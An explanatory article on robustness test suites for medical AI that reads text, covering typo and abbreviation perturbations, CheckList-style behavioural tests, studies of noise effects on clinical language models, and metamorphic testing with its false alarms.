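# Robustness Test Suites for Medical AI That Reads Text

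## What a robustness test suite is and who uses it

A robustness test suite for medical AI is a collection of tests that change a tool's input text in controlled ways and compare the tool's answers before and after. The change may be a typo, an abbreviation, a different tone or a false statement. The suite records the cases where the answer changes when it should stay the same, or stays the same when it should change.

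In one test of medical language models, the model reads two clinical sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model trained on about two million hospital notes, correctly judged that "No apparent residual symptoms" contradicts "The patient has severe abdominal pain." Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, then swapped two neighbouring letters in each sentence, so that "symptoms" became "symtpoms" and "severe" became "seveer". A doctor would still read both sentences easily, but ClinicalBERT changed its answer to "neutral". On the test set this example comes from, the model's accuracy was 82% with clean text and 76% with at most one such swap per example.

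The swap is a perturbation, a controlled change to an input that testers make to see how it affects the output. They compare the system's outputs for each pair of original and changed inputs. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs vary in ways it should be able to handle.

ClinicalBERT is several generations old, and whether a newer model shares the weakness depends on the task. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos lowered the accuracy of a small decision model called Tev1-0.8B by 12 points on general-language sentence pairs like the one above. On descriptions of patients awaiting triage, the same typos changed at most 3% of its answers, because a case description contains several clues to the same conclusion and some remain readable.

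### What clinical NLP systems do, and how developers score them

A clinical natural language processing (NLP) system is software that classifies or summarises medical text, extracts information from it, or answers questions about it. Some systems pick out the diagnoses and drugs in a note, or link a test to the problem it revealed. Others predict outcomes. For example, *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2022) examines models that take an admission note and return the probability of death in hospital and of each likely diagnosis at discharge.

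Triage tools sort patients' messages by urgency and can rate them too high or too low. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of patient-facing triage, Claude Opus 4.7 in the benchmark's "prompted" condition chose the right urgency level 63.7% of the time, too high a level 32.6% and too low a level 3.7%. Newer tools built on large language models include chatbots that talk with patients and agents that review whole records. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) list both among current uses in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. Most deployed tools are simpler. According to Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, they receive the clinical information once and return a judgement, and cannot ask a follow-up question.

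The standard way to score such a system is held-out evaluation. Experts label a collection of texts with the right answers. The developer trains the system on most of the texts and reports how well its answers match the labels on the rest. MedNLI, the dataset behind the "symtpoms" example, has 11,232 sentence pairs for training, 1,395 for tuning and 1,422 for the final test. For large language models, the held-out set is often a public benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure.

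Accuracy alone can mislead. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of notes mention a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it. Better metrics solve that problem, but they don't change the text in the test set, which often doesn't come from patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 clinical studies of large language models, of which only 1,048 used real patient data. The others used simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks.

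### Why the test data can share the training data's blind spots

Held-out text usually comes from the same source as the training text, so a shortcut that works on the training text also works on the held-out text. To build MedNLI, for example, doctors read a line from a patient's history and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple classifier on the doctors' statements alone, without the history. It scored 62.6 on the held-out test, where guessing would have scored 33.3.

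The classifier could do so because the doctors wrote in patterns. An easy way to write something false about an intensive-care patient is to say that the patient is fine, and 83.8% of the pairs that fitted this pattern were labeled "contradiction". After a filtering program set aside the pairs whose labels were easy to guess from such patterns, the classifier's score on the rest fell to 40. This doesn't prove that ClinicalBERT took the same shortcut, but its held-out score could not have revealed it, because the shortcut works just as well on the held-out pairs. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about fake-news and sarcasm detectors, which can exploit text length in both the training and test data of an ordinary split.

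Clinical datasets also contain shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) audited datasets of images, text and tables, and found cues in each that came from how the data was collected and had nothing to do with the patient. In the estimated worst case, a model that relies on such cues could lose more than 0.2 of AUC, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

MedNLI's histories, like the notes in many other clinical datasets, come from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a single centre. Other hospitals have different patients, and their staff write notes differently. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out that the makers of GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b do not disclose their training data, which may include MIMIC-III. If it does, the test notes were not held out from training.

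Curated test text also tends to be cleaner than what people type. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* describes tools that missed "byopsi" and "methastasis" in patients' posts because their developers had built them on correct spellings.

Even where the data are sound, a hospital that compares models by a single score can miss large differences in their behaviour. The three models in van Aken and colleagues' study scored 84.3, 84.0 and 82.6 (AUC as a percentage) at predicting death in hospital. The researchers then changed the patient's age in all 9,829 test notes to see how the predictions would respond. The risk of death estimated by the model called CORe changed strongly with age, while BioBERT's estimate barely changed until the patient was over 90.

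### Behavioural testing and CheckList

Software engineers have long checked programs with behavioural, or black-box, testing. The tester supplies an input and checks the output, ignoring how the program produced it. The tutorial *Behavioral Testing of NLP models* (2020) gives the example of a function that adds two numbers. Given 1 and 0, it must return 1, however the code is written.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities a model needs, such as handling negation, typos, names or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test.

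A minimum functionality test is a set of very simple cases with known answers. Given "The patient denies chest pain", a tool that lists current symptoms must not list chest pain. A template with slots for the verb ("denies", "does not report") and the symptom turns that one sentence into hundreds. Even cases this simple reveal errors that held-out data miss. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was 91.5% accurate on held-out sentences containing a negation, but failed 84.8% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

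In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, then checks that the answer stays the same. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) offers a suitable pair: "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" and "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy." A tool that extracts treatment plans should return the same plan for both.

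Xia's November 2026 study is a large invariance test. It presented 400 real cases in six styles, including anxious, dialectal and poorly educated, while keeping the clinical facts fixed. The diagnostic accuracy of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon varied by less than 3 percentage points across the styles. The cases involved common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information, so the result is limited evidence of how the models handle rare diseases or incomplete notes.

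A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. One record in Moradi and colleagues' study mentions mild aortic stenosis on an echocardiogram, and the sentence paired with it said the echocardiogram showed narrowing of the aorta. The researchers changed "showed" to "did not show", which made "contradiction" the correct answer, but ClinicalBERT answered "neutral". A directional test doesn't always need a single right answer. For example, a model that predicts death in hospital should not lower its estimate when a line reporting septic shock is added to the note.

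Invariance and directional tests need no labelled answers because they check two outputs against a rule about how they should relate, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. The tests can therefore run on ordinary, unannotated notes. Minimum functionality tests do need labels, but their sentences are so simple that labelling them takes little work.

Some evidence suggests that the grid itself helps. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs worth investigating, while those with the list of capabilities and the template tool wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. But good templates take effort to design, a complaint that *AutoTestForge* (2025) repeats in its account of CheckList's successors.

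Both clinical teams mentioned above adapted the method. Moradi and colleagues applied sixteen kinds of noise to sentences from existing test sets instead of using templates. Van Aken and colleagues reported only how much predictions changed, without scoring them as right or wrong, because a patient's record shows only one of many possible courses of care and may reflect the biases of the people who provided it.

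Passing a test proves less than failing one. When three commercial products passed some simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the products were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### Automatic and semi-automatic tests

In an automatic test, a program generates the changed inputs and nobody checks each one. In a semi-automatic test, a person checks the generated inputs and corrects or discards them as needed. Automatic tests can run many thousands of cases overnight, but some changes may alter the text's medical meaning, so a tool that responds to the new meaning appears to fail.

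Moradi and colleagues measured that risk by showing altered samples to ten people with medical training. Twelve of the sixteen methods, including letter errors, abbreviations and changes of verb tense, seemed unlikely to change the meaning, and a majority of the reviewers judged 87% of those samples understandable and unchanged in meaning. For the other four methods (deleting a word, negating a sentence, reordering words and substituting synonyms), the figure was 30%, and another 40% of the samples no longer made sense. The researchers therefore applied the twelve methods automatically, but for the other four they read and corrected samples by hand until they had 200 for each method and dataset.

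Whether an edit to the text changes the correct output depends on the task. Changing "has" to "had" doesn't affect which disease names a tool should pick out, but it may well change the right answer to a question about the patient's condition today.

Language models can now do part of the checking. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) generated ten rewordings for each of 200 medical questions. One model kept only the rewordings that implied the original and followed from it, a second model judged those that remained, and a clinician audited the result. The researchers did not rely on the usual similarity scores, which may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close matches.

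### Who can run the tests, and what they can change

Developers have the most information about a model. A company that trains its own has the training data, the model's internals and a record of past bugs, and when a test fails it can add examples, retrain or move a decision threshold. It can still miss many bugs. Microsoft's sentiment-analysis team had tested its product extensively and received fault reports from a wide base of customers. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, in a session of about five hours with CheckList, the team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

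Many medical tools are built on a large language model from another company. Their developers cannot inspect that model's training data, but they can change the instructions it receives, the records it can access and the software around it.

Independent testers, such as university researchers, can usually see only a model's inputs and outputs, which is enough for behavioural testing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon through the paid interfaces open to any customer. By contrast, many adversarial attacks, which search for the most damaging change to an input, require access to the model's internal weights. Outside testers can vary the text and any settings the interface exposes. McKinney and colleagues advise using a locked model version, sending each case in a fresh session and fixing the settings that control randomness. Otherwise, a changed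 answer may come from a model update or from the previous patient's case.

Outside testers who find a failure can publish it but not fix it, and they cannot determine from behavioural tests whether it came from a cause such as mislabelled training data. They also tend to test the model alone. A hospital product built on GPT-6.2 Astra has its own instructions and way of fetching records, so a good result for the model may not hold for the product.

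Buyers and end users see the least of the system, often just the product's screen, and may not know which model version is running. They can change the text they enter, restrict the tool to certain wards or tasks, or decline to buy it. A hospital also has its own patients' notes, with local abbreviations, which other testers usually lack. Because a tool developed at one hospital may be overfitted to that hospital, McKinney and colleagues recommend evaluating it at others.

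A clinician or patient can run a minimal invariance test by asking a tool the same question twice in different words. One mismatch is weak evidence that the wording changed the answer, because answers also vary when the wording stays the same. Xia submitted each case three times without changes, with randomness set as low as the settings allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, and Qwen4-Max did so in 83.5%.

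## Tests with misspellings, abbreviations and other noise

In 2021, Moradi and colleagues wrote sixteen methods to imitate the noise in clinical text, such as keyboard slips, missing words and improvised abbreviations. Seven methods alter characters and nine alter whole words. The letter swaps that misled ClinicalBERT come from this set.

| Method | Example | Checked by a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | seizure → sezure | No |
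| Insert a letter | patient → pataient | No |
| Change letter case | nasal → NASAL | No |
| Use a common misspelling | pacemaker → pacemkaer | No |
| Repeat a letter | abdominal → abdomminal | No |
| Hit a neighbouring key | metastasis → metastasos | No |
| Swap neighbouring letters | found → fuond | No |
| Abbreviate a phrase | shortness of breath → SOB | No |
| Spell out an abbreviation | GI → gastrointestinal | No |
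| Repeat a word | seizure activity → seizure seizure activity | No |
| Mismatch subject and verb | patient has → patient have | No |
| Change verb tense | revealed → reveals | No |
| Delete a word | acutely short of breath → short of breath | Yes |
| Add or remove a negation | developed hypotension → did not develop hypotension | Yes |
| Reorder words | listed in the Treatment Plan → in the Plan Treatment listed | Yes |
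| Substitute a synonym | tolerate procedure → tolerate therapy | Yes |

The rules keep most of the errors mild. Letter deletion and insertion leave the first and last letters of a word unchanged, and the neighbouring-key method imitates hitting a key next to the intended one. The common misspellings come from a Wikipedia list, and the abbreviations come from Wikipedia and three other public websites, including a guide for caregivers.

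### Losses in three clinical models

The researchers tested ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo, three models further trained on the intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III. Each model performed four tasks. On EBM PICO, it marked the phrases in clinical-trial abstracts that name the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes. On i2b2-2010, it classified how two items in a patient report relate, for example whether a test revealed a problem or a doctor ordered the test to investigate one. MedNLI is the sentence-pair task from the opening example. On ClinicalSTS-2019, the model rated the similarity of two sentences from Mayo Clinic records on a scale from 0 to 5.

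The next table shows the average loss over the seven character-level methods, in points out of 100. The first figure in each cell is for at most one change per text and the second for at most four.

| Task | ClinicalBERT | ClinicalXLNet | ClinicalELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM PICO | 6.11 → 12.03 | 7.34 → 12.18 | 5.10 → 10.60 |
| i2b2-2010 | 4.54 → 10.05 | 4.83 → 10.36 | 4.14 → 9.14 |
| MedNLI | 6.31 → 12.19 | 6.73 → 10.85 | 4.70 → 9.70 |
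| ClinicalSTS-2019 | 8.10 → 13.05 | 8.87 → 12.87 | 6.14 → 10.61 |

The rows use different measures, so points are not exactly equivalent across rows. MedNLI is scored by accuracy, ClinicalSTS-2019 by correlation with human ratings, and the other two by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly reported items.

ClinicalBERT's accuracy on MedNLI was 82.35% without changes. It fell by 6.31 points with one change and by 12.19 with four, so the first change lowered accuracy more than the next three combined. With four changes, the model misjudged about three in ten pairs.

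Word-level noise did similar harm. ClinicalBERT lost 6.21 points on MedNLI with one word-level change and 11.24 with four. The largest average loss in the study was 15.33 points, for ClinicalELMo on sentence similarity with four word-level changes.

Character noise reduced ClinicalELMo's performance the least on every task, and the researchers suggest this is because it builds each word from its letters. BERT-type models, like today's large language models, split unfamiliar words into fragments called tokens, and one wrong letter can change how the model splits the whole word. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that editing a single character disturbs the sequence of tokens far more than dropping a word does.

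ClinicalELMo scored lowest on clean text and was still last with four character changes on MedNLI, at 68.8% against 70.2% for ClinicalBERT and 74.3% for ClinicalXLNet. Its small drop in score therefore doesn't make it the best choice for messy notes.

The averages also hide differences between types of change. With one change per text, ClinicalBERT lost 3.4 points on MedNLI when the program repeated a word and 4.7 when it spelled out an abbreviation. Introducing an abbreviation and changing the case of a word each lowered the score by 7.2 points.

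A single letter error reduced performance least on i2b2-2010, the relation extraction task. According to the researchers, the answer depends on a few important terms, so the model still gets it right if the noise misses them. They also trained each model three more times and found no significant difference between the runs, so the losses were not due to chance in a single run.

### Which methods can run without a human check

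A lower score on noisy text is a failure only if a person could still have read the text correctly. In the survey, ten medically trained reviewers each judged 50 altered samples, 30 from the twelve methods the researchers expected to be harmless and 20 from the other four.

By majority vote, 26 of the first 30 kept their meaning and one changed it. The vote was tied on the other three. Only six of the remaining 20 kept their meaning. Five made sense but meant something else, eight no longer made sense, and the vote was tied on one.

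Moradi and colleagues ran twelve methods automatically and the other four semi-automatically, because more than half of the samples those four produce may have a different right answer or none at all. If nobody checks them, a model that responds sensibly to the new text will be counted as failing. Checking by hand was slow, so they stopped at 200 samples per method and dataset. It also changed what some of the tests measured. Once a person had corrected the label of a negated sentence, the model could pass only by changing its answer, which makes the test directional.

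The survey supports the division in general, but its thirty samples cover twelve methods. That leaves two or three samples each, too few to judge any single method or to show, for example, whether spelling out abbreviations goes wrong more often than changing letter case. The reviewers also agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

More recent tools use a language model to review the altered text. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM program with 68 ready-made perturbations for general text. The program is meant to let different studies apply exactly the same changes, because results are hard to compare when researchers each write their own typo generator. In Tran's test, Llama-3.3-70B classified the meaning as unchanged in every sample with altered formatting, but in only 74% of samples with word-level changes such as typos, dropped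 words and synonyms.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made a similar mix of changes and judged that 99.8% of their altered questions kept all the crucial information, a much higher figure than Tran's. Tran's judge compared meanings, while Romanou and colleagues asked whether the question was still answerable and had the same right answer. The second standard is more useful for testing a particular tool, because a text can lose some of its meaning without affecting the answer.

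### Weaknesses of generated noise

Of the seven character-level methods, only the list of common misspellings uses mistakes that people are known to make. It also lowered scores the most in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. On MedNLI, it lowered ClinicalBERT's score by 8.4 points, compared with 5.3 to 7.2 points for the other six methods. This is some reason to suspect that random errors understate the effect of real ones, although the comparison is imperfect because the list limits which words can change. The list also comes from Wikipedia, so it reflects the errors of people writing encyclopaedia articles, which may differ from those of tired clinicians typing drug names.

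Random noise also spreads errors evenly, whereas some people type much worse than others. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that addresses this by giving each fictional staff member an individual typo rate, so that some write messier notes throughout a patient's stay.

The same project's developers first handled abbreviations as Moradi and colleagues did, with a fixed list and a find-and-replace program. Some abbreviations had meanings too complex for this method, so they switched to a language model that fits the abbreviation to the sentence. Spelling abbreviations out is even riskier, because many have several meanings. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and a program that picks the wrong one changes the patient's recorded history.

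Synonyms are the weakest part of the 2021 suite. Moradi and colleagues took frequent words from their datasets and used a language tool called SketchEngine to find others that appear in similar contexts. But words can share contexts without sharing a meaning, as "procedure" and "therapy" do, or "hypertension" and "hypotension". A medical dictionary helps only partly. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* used BioSyn, a program that matches biomedical terms to their synonyms. It correctly turned "fever" into "pyrexia", but it also turned "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, into "stethoscope". *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology* left synonyms out of the noise test for its colonoscopy-report tool, partly because a term like "adenoma" has no exact equivalent.

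Noise tests need to treat numbers separately. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped neighbouring characters in school mathematics problems that four small open models had solved correctly. When the swap hit a numeral, the answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it did not. But swapping two digits usually produces another number, and no reader could tell what the original was. If "15 mg" becomes "51 mg", a tool that checks doses should respond differently. Testers should therefore leave digits in clinical text alone or count altered digits as changes of clinical fact.

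### Typos, homophones and missing words in language models

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, applied similar noise to more recent systems. They tested BlueBERT, a BERT-type model for biomedical text, and two generative models that the main text calls only GPT and Llama. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by type of disease and answer questions about a medical note. They tested BlueBERT on only the first two.

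The researchers used three kinds of noise, each at three strengths. They introduced typos, replaced words with homophones ("disease" with "decease") or removed words, which they call redaction. The strongest setting was 50% for typos and redaction and 30% for homophones, far more than most real text contains. The article cites research suggesting that about 14% of health-related searches contain a typo.

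Joshi and colleagues call a result stable if the score falls by less than 5% of its original value. With typos, the score was stable or better in 15 of 24 combinations of model, task and noise strength, and with homophones in 17. Redaction did more harm, with only 8 of 24 combinations stable and 4 in which the score fell by more than half. This makes sense because a reader can often recover a misspelt word but not a missing one.

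The article's headline figure is that performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases (56%). The 270 cases count accuracy, precision, recall and other measures separately for the same 72 combinations, so they give no more evidence than the 72 combinations do.

By the 5% standard, every average loss in Moradi and colleagues' study would count as a decrease, even when only one letter was changed. The results for BlueBERT, an older type of model, are evidence against the idea that newer models are sturdier. On the two tasks that BlueBERT, GPT and Llama all performed, BlueBERT was stable in 44 of 72 cases, while GPT was stable or better in 36 and Llama in 34. GPT also accounted for 12 of the 15 cases in which a score fell by more than half. The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the studies, since an abstract about heart disease mentions the heart many times, whereas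 a MedNLI pair may depend on one word.

Scores rose in 38 of the 270 cases when the text became noisier, but a higher score does not always mean a better answer. For example, an abstract on gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", and the model answered "neoplasm" (a tumour) when given the clean text. When typos garbled "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the labelled answer. Both answers describe gallbladder cancer, so the noise raised the score by hiding evidence for a valid answer.

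Joshi and colleagues also found that performance generally fell as health terms made up a larger share of the altered words. This effect was visible at the lowest noise level but disappeared at the higher ones, where so much of the text was damaged that the type of word hardly mattered. In their manual review of individual cases, errors in words such as "in" or "off" usually had no effect, while errors in terms that identified the disease did. A test that picks words at random will therefore show smaller losses than one that targets clinical terms, so testers should state which method they used.

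### A June 2026 study of reworded questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* is a needed check on how models handle synonyms and restructured sentences, but its conclusions are stronger than its results. It tests GPT-3.5, Llama3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. According to the abstract, models "often break down under syntactic reordering", but GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell only from 99.2% on the original questions to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with restructured sentences. Across the five models, synonyms lowered the rate by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points and restructuring lowered it by 4.6 to 5.8.

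Even these small losses are hard to interpret. The paper defines its measure as the share of valid responses but later discusses it as accuracy, so a reader cannot tell how many right answers became wrong. The procedure also keeps only the rewordings closest to the original question, which would tend to make the models look steadier. The word-level changes were synonyms, so the results do not show how the models handle misspellings.

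For misspellings, the paper relies on RAmBLA, a 2024 test in which GPT-4's score on biomedical questions stayed at 0.84 out of 1 with three typos.

### Where newer models have improved

The clearest improvement is in handling changes of form that don't affect meaning. ClinicalBERT lost 7.2 points when one word changed case. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tests a tool that answers clinicians' questions from tables of trial results. Lower case, brand names for drugs, abbreviated disease names and shorthand for drug classes changed the share of exactly correct answers by −0.3 to +1.3 points. A typing error in a clinical term still lowered that share by 5.9 points.

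On general-knowledge questions, typos now lower the best models' scores only slightly. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2%. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typos changed fewer answers in larger decision models than in smaller ones.

Other results show that size and general ability are not enough to make a model robust to noise. Romanou and colleagues also tested word-level changes, including typos, split words and extra spaces, and looked for the most harmful one on each of six benchmarks. These changes lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The open models they tested, from the Llama and Qwen families, lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. These are worst cases, so they are not comparable with the averages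 from 2021, but the commercial models' losses were in roughly the same range as those of much smaller models.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four general benchmarks, with a keyboard typo in one word in ten. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was larger with reasoning set to high, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Part of the loss may come from altered numerals, since one of the benchmarks consists of mathematics problems.

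Correcting the text first does not reliably restore accuracy. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues found that a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on a reading-comprehension task, but lowered accuracy further when the errors were swapped letters, because it replaced some words with the wrong dictionary word. When the model rewrote the passage itself before answering, accuracy on the same task fell from 73% to 13%. In clinical text, a wrong correction could be worse than the typo, since it can change one drug's name into another's and leave no sign of the error.

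A high score on clean text does not predict a small loss on noisy text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models that sort users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy almost nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 1.3 points. The experiment used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio may not hold for others.

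### Where evidence is missing

There is less medical evidence on recent models, and some of it is worrying. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added character-, word- and sentence-level noise to mental-health text and tested twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twelve became less accurate at classifying posts as the noise increased. On a five-point scale, GPT-4.1's rating of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to people seeking emotional support fell from 4.59 to 1.92. The noise was not limited to misspellings, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop they caused.

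*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) reports that abbreviations and missing units made 17 language models substantially worse at working with clinical measurements. The paper advises clinicians to write out units and especially to avoid combining abbreviations with missing units. Abbreviated disease names, however, hardly affected the tool for trial tables, most likely because the two tests abbreviated different things. Hospitals whose notes contain a lot of local shorthand cannot rely on either result.

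None of these studies repeated the 2021 suite on MedNLI with a current model, so there is no current result directly comparable to ClinicalBERT's loss of 6.31 points. None tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on misspelt clinical text either. The nearest result is Xia's finding that dialectal and poorly educated styles barely affected those models, but a writing style combines spelling with vocabulary and tone. Wording can matter more than spelling. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), retelling cases in a patient's own voice lowered the scores of twelve open clinical models by about ten points.

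Nearly all of the evidence also comes from English text, and typing errors have different effects in other scripts. Each Korean syllable is written with several letters, so one typing error can produce a different syllable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such errors reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did. A tool that passes an English noise test may still fail on Korean clinical notes.

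## How a test decides that a changed answer is wrong

A program can make thousands of altered copies of a hospital's notes overnight by adding typos or rewording them, but nobody has written down the right answer for each copy. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran 561,267 tests on three language models. A clinician would need about five working years to label that many answers at one minute each. Existing labels help a little, because a harmless change doesn't alter the right answer, but most of a hospital's notes were never labeled.

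Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of judging whether an output is right. In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way around it called metamorphic testing (Terragni, *From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). It uses the metamorphic relations behind invariance and directional tests. For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so a squaring function that returns different results for 1,373 and −1,373 has a bug. The tester can find the bug without knowing the square of 1,373.

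### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation has two parts. The input relation, Rᵢ, describes how the changed input differs from the original. The output relation, Rₒ, describes how the two outputs must then compare. If f is the tool, x₁ the original input and x₂ the changed input, the rule is:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The test fails when the input relation holds and the output relation does not. Here are two clinical examples:

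| | Invariance test | Directional test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (f) | Lists the drugs and doses in a note | Estimates the probability of death in hospital |
| Original input (x₁) | "Shortness of breath on exertion. Started furosemide 40 mg daily." | An admission note with "lactate 1.8 mmol/L" |
| Changed input (x₂) | "SOB on exertion. Started furosemide 40 mg daily." | The same note with "lactate 5.2 mmol/L" |
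| Input relation | x₂ abbreviates one symptom | x₂ raises lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues |
| Output relation | f(x₂) = f(x₁) | f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁) − 0.01 |
| A pair that fails | "furosemide 40 mg", then an empty list | 0.12, then 0.09 |

If the two drug lists in the invariance test differ, at least one must be wrong, and a program can report the failure without identifying which. The directional test has a tolerance of 0.01 so that a trivial dip in the estimate does not count as a failure.

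Some bad tools pass both tests. If the drug tool reads "40 mg" as "400 mg" in both notes, its answers agree and it passes. A mortality model that ignores lactate predicts a risk of 0.12 both times and also passes, because the relation requires only that the predicted risk not fall. The tester has to require a rise to catch that model.

Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, pair two edits to mathematical word problems, one that must leave the answer unchanged and one that must change it. A model that repeats a memorised solution gives the same answer every time, so only the second edit can expose it. In their experiments, though, the second edit did little to help detect wrong answers. It can also mark a correct answer wrong, because doubling a number changes the answer only if the number is used in the calculation. The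 same problem arises with clinical findings, since a higher lactate may barely change the estimate for a patient whose risk of death is already close to 100%.

### What 560,000 tests caught and missed

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent. One of the others requires that, when two texts are joined, the tool return everything it returned for each text alone, which would suit a tool that lists diagnoses.

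A program using 36 of the relations tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, judged sentence pairs as in MedNLI, rated sentiment and named the relation between two items in a text. All the material was general English.

The average failure rate was 18%, and rates for individual test relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests and Hermes 2 failed 21%. The test relation with the 80% rate swapped two items that had a one-way relationship and required the model to name the opposite relationship. In a clinical version, a tool that says aspirin "caused" a bleed should say that the bleed was "caused by" aspirin when the tester reverses the order. These models are several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. The comparison with labelled data is more useful because it concerns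 the method rather than the models.

The original texts came from labeled datasets, so Cho and colleagues could check each original answer against its label and see whether the relation had flagged the same case. The shares below add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

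The relations missed 27% of cases, in which the model answered wrongly about the original text and stayed consistent after the text was changed. A model that misreads a sentence will often misread the paraphrase in the same way. Labels missed 11%, in which the model's original answer was right but its answer to the changed input broke the relation. The second answer is probably the wrong one, and the labels did not cover it.

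That 11% overstates what the relations add. Some of the reported faults are false alarms, and a team with labels could find many of the same faults by reusing those labels on harmlessly changed texts. Relations are still useful for unlabelled notes, but a hospital also needs a small labelled set to find the errors that a tool makes consistently.

### Why a reported failure may be false

Cho and colleagues then read a sample of the reported failures, three from nearly every combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The sample size is 967 in the body of their paper and 937 in its introduction. Because each combination had equal weight, a relation that failed thousands of times counted no more than one that failed rarely. The share of real faults among all of the roughly 99,000 reported failures could therefore be higher or lower.

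The most common cause of a false alarm was a change that did too much or too little. For example, in the question "What is the capital of Chile?", the misspelling program turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The program scored how similar two free-text answers were and counted them as different if the score was below 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program counted "unknown" and other ways of saying the same thing as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The sentence-pair task had no such errors because it allows only three answers. For the same reason, a clinical tool that returns a diagnosis code or an urgency level is much easier to test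 than one that writes a summary.

A medical answer can also change and remain acceptable. *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models* counts separately the answers that changed in meaning but were still medically sound.

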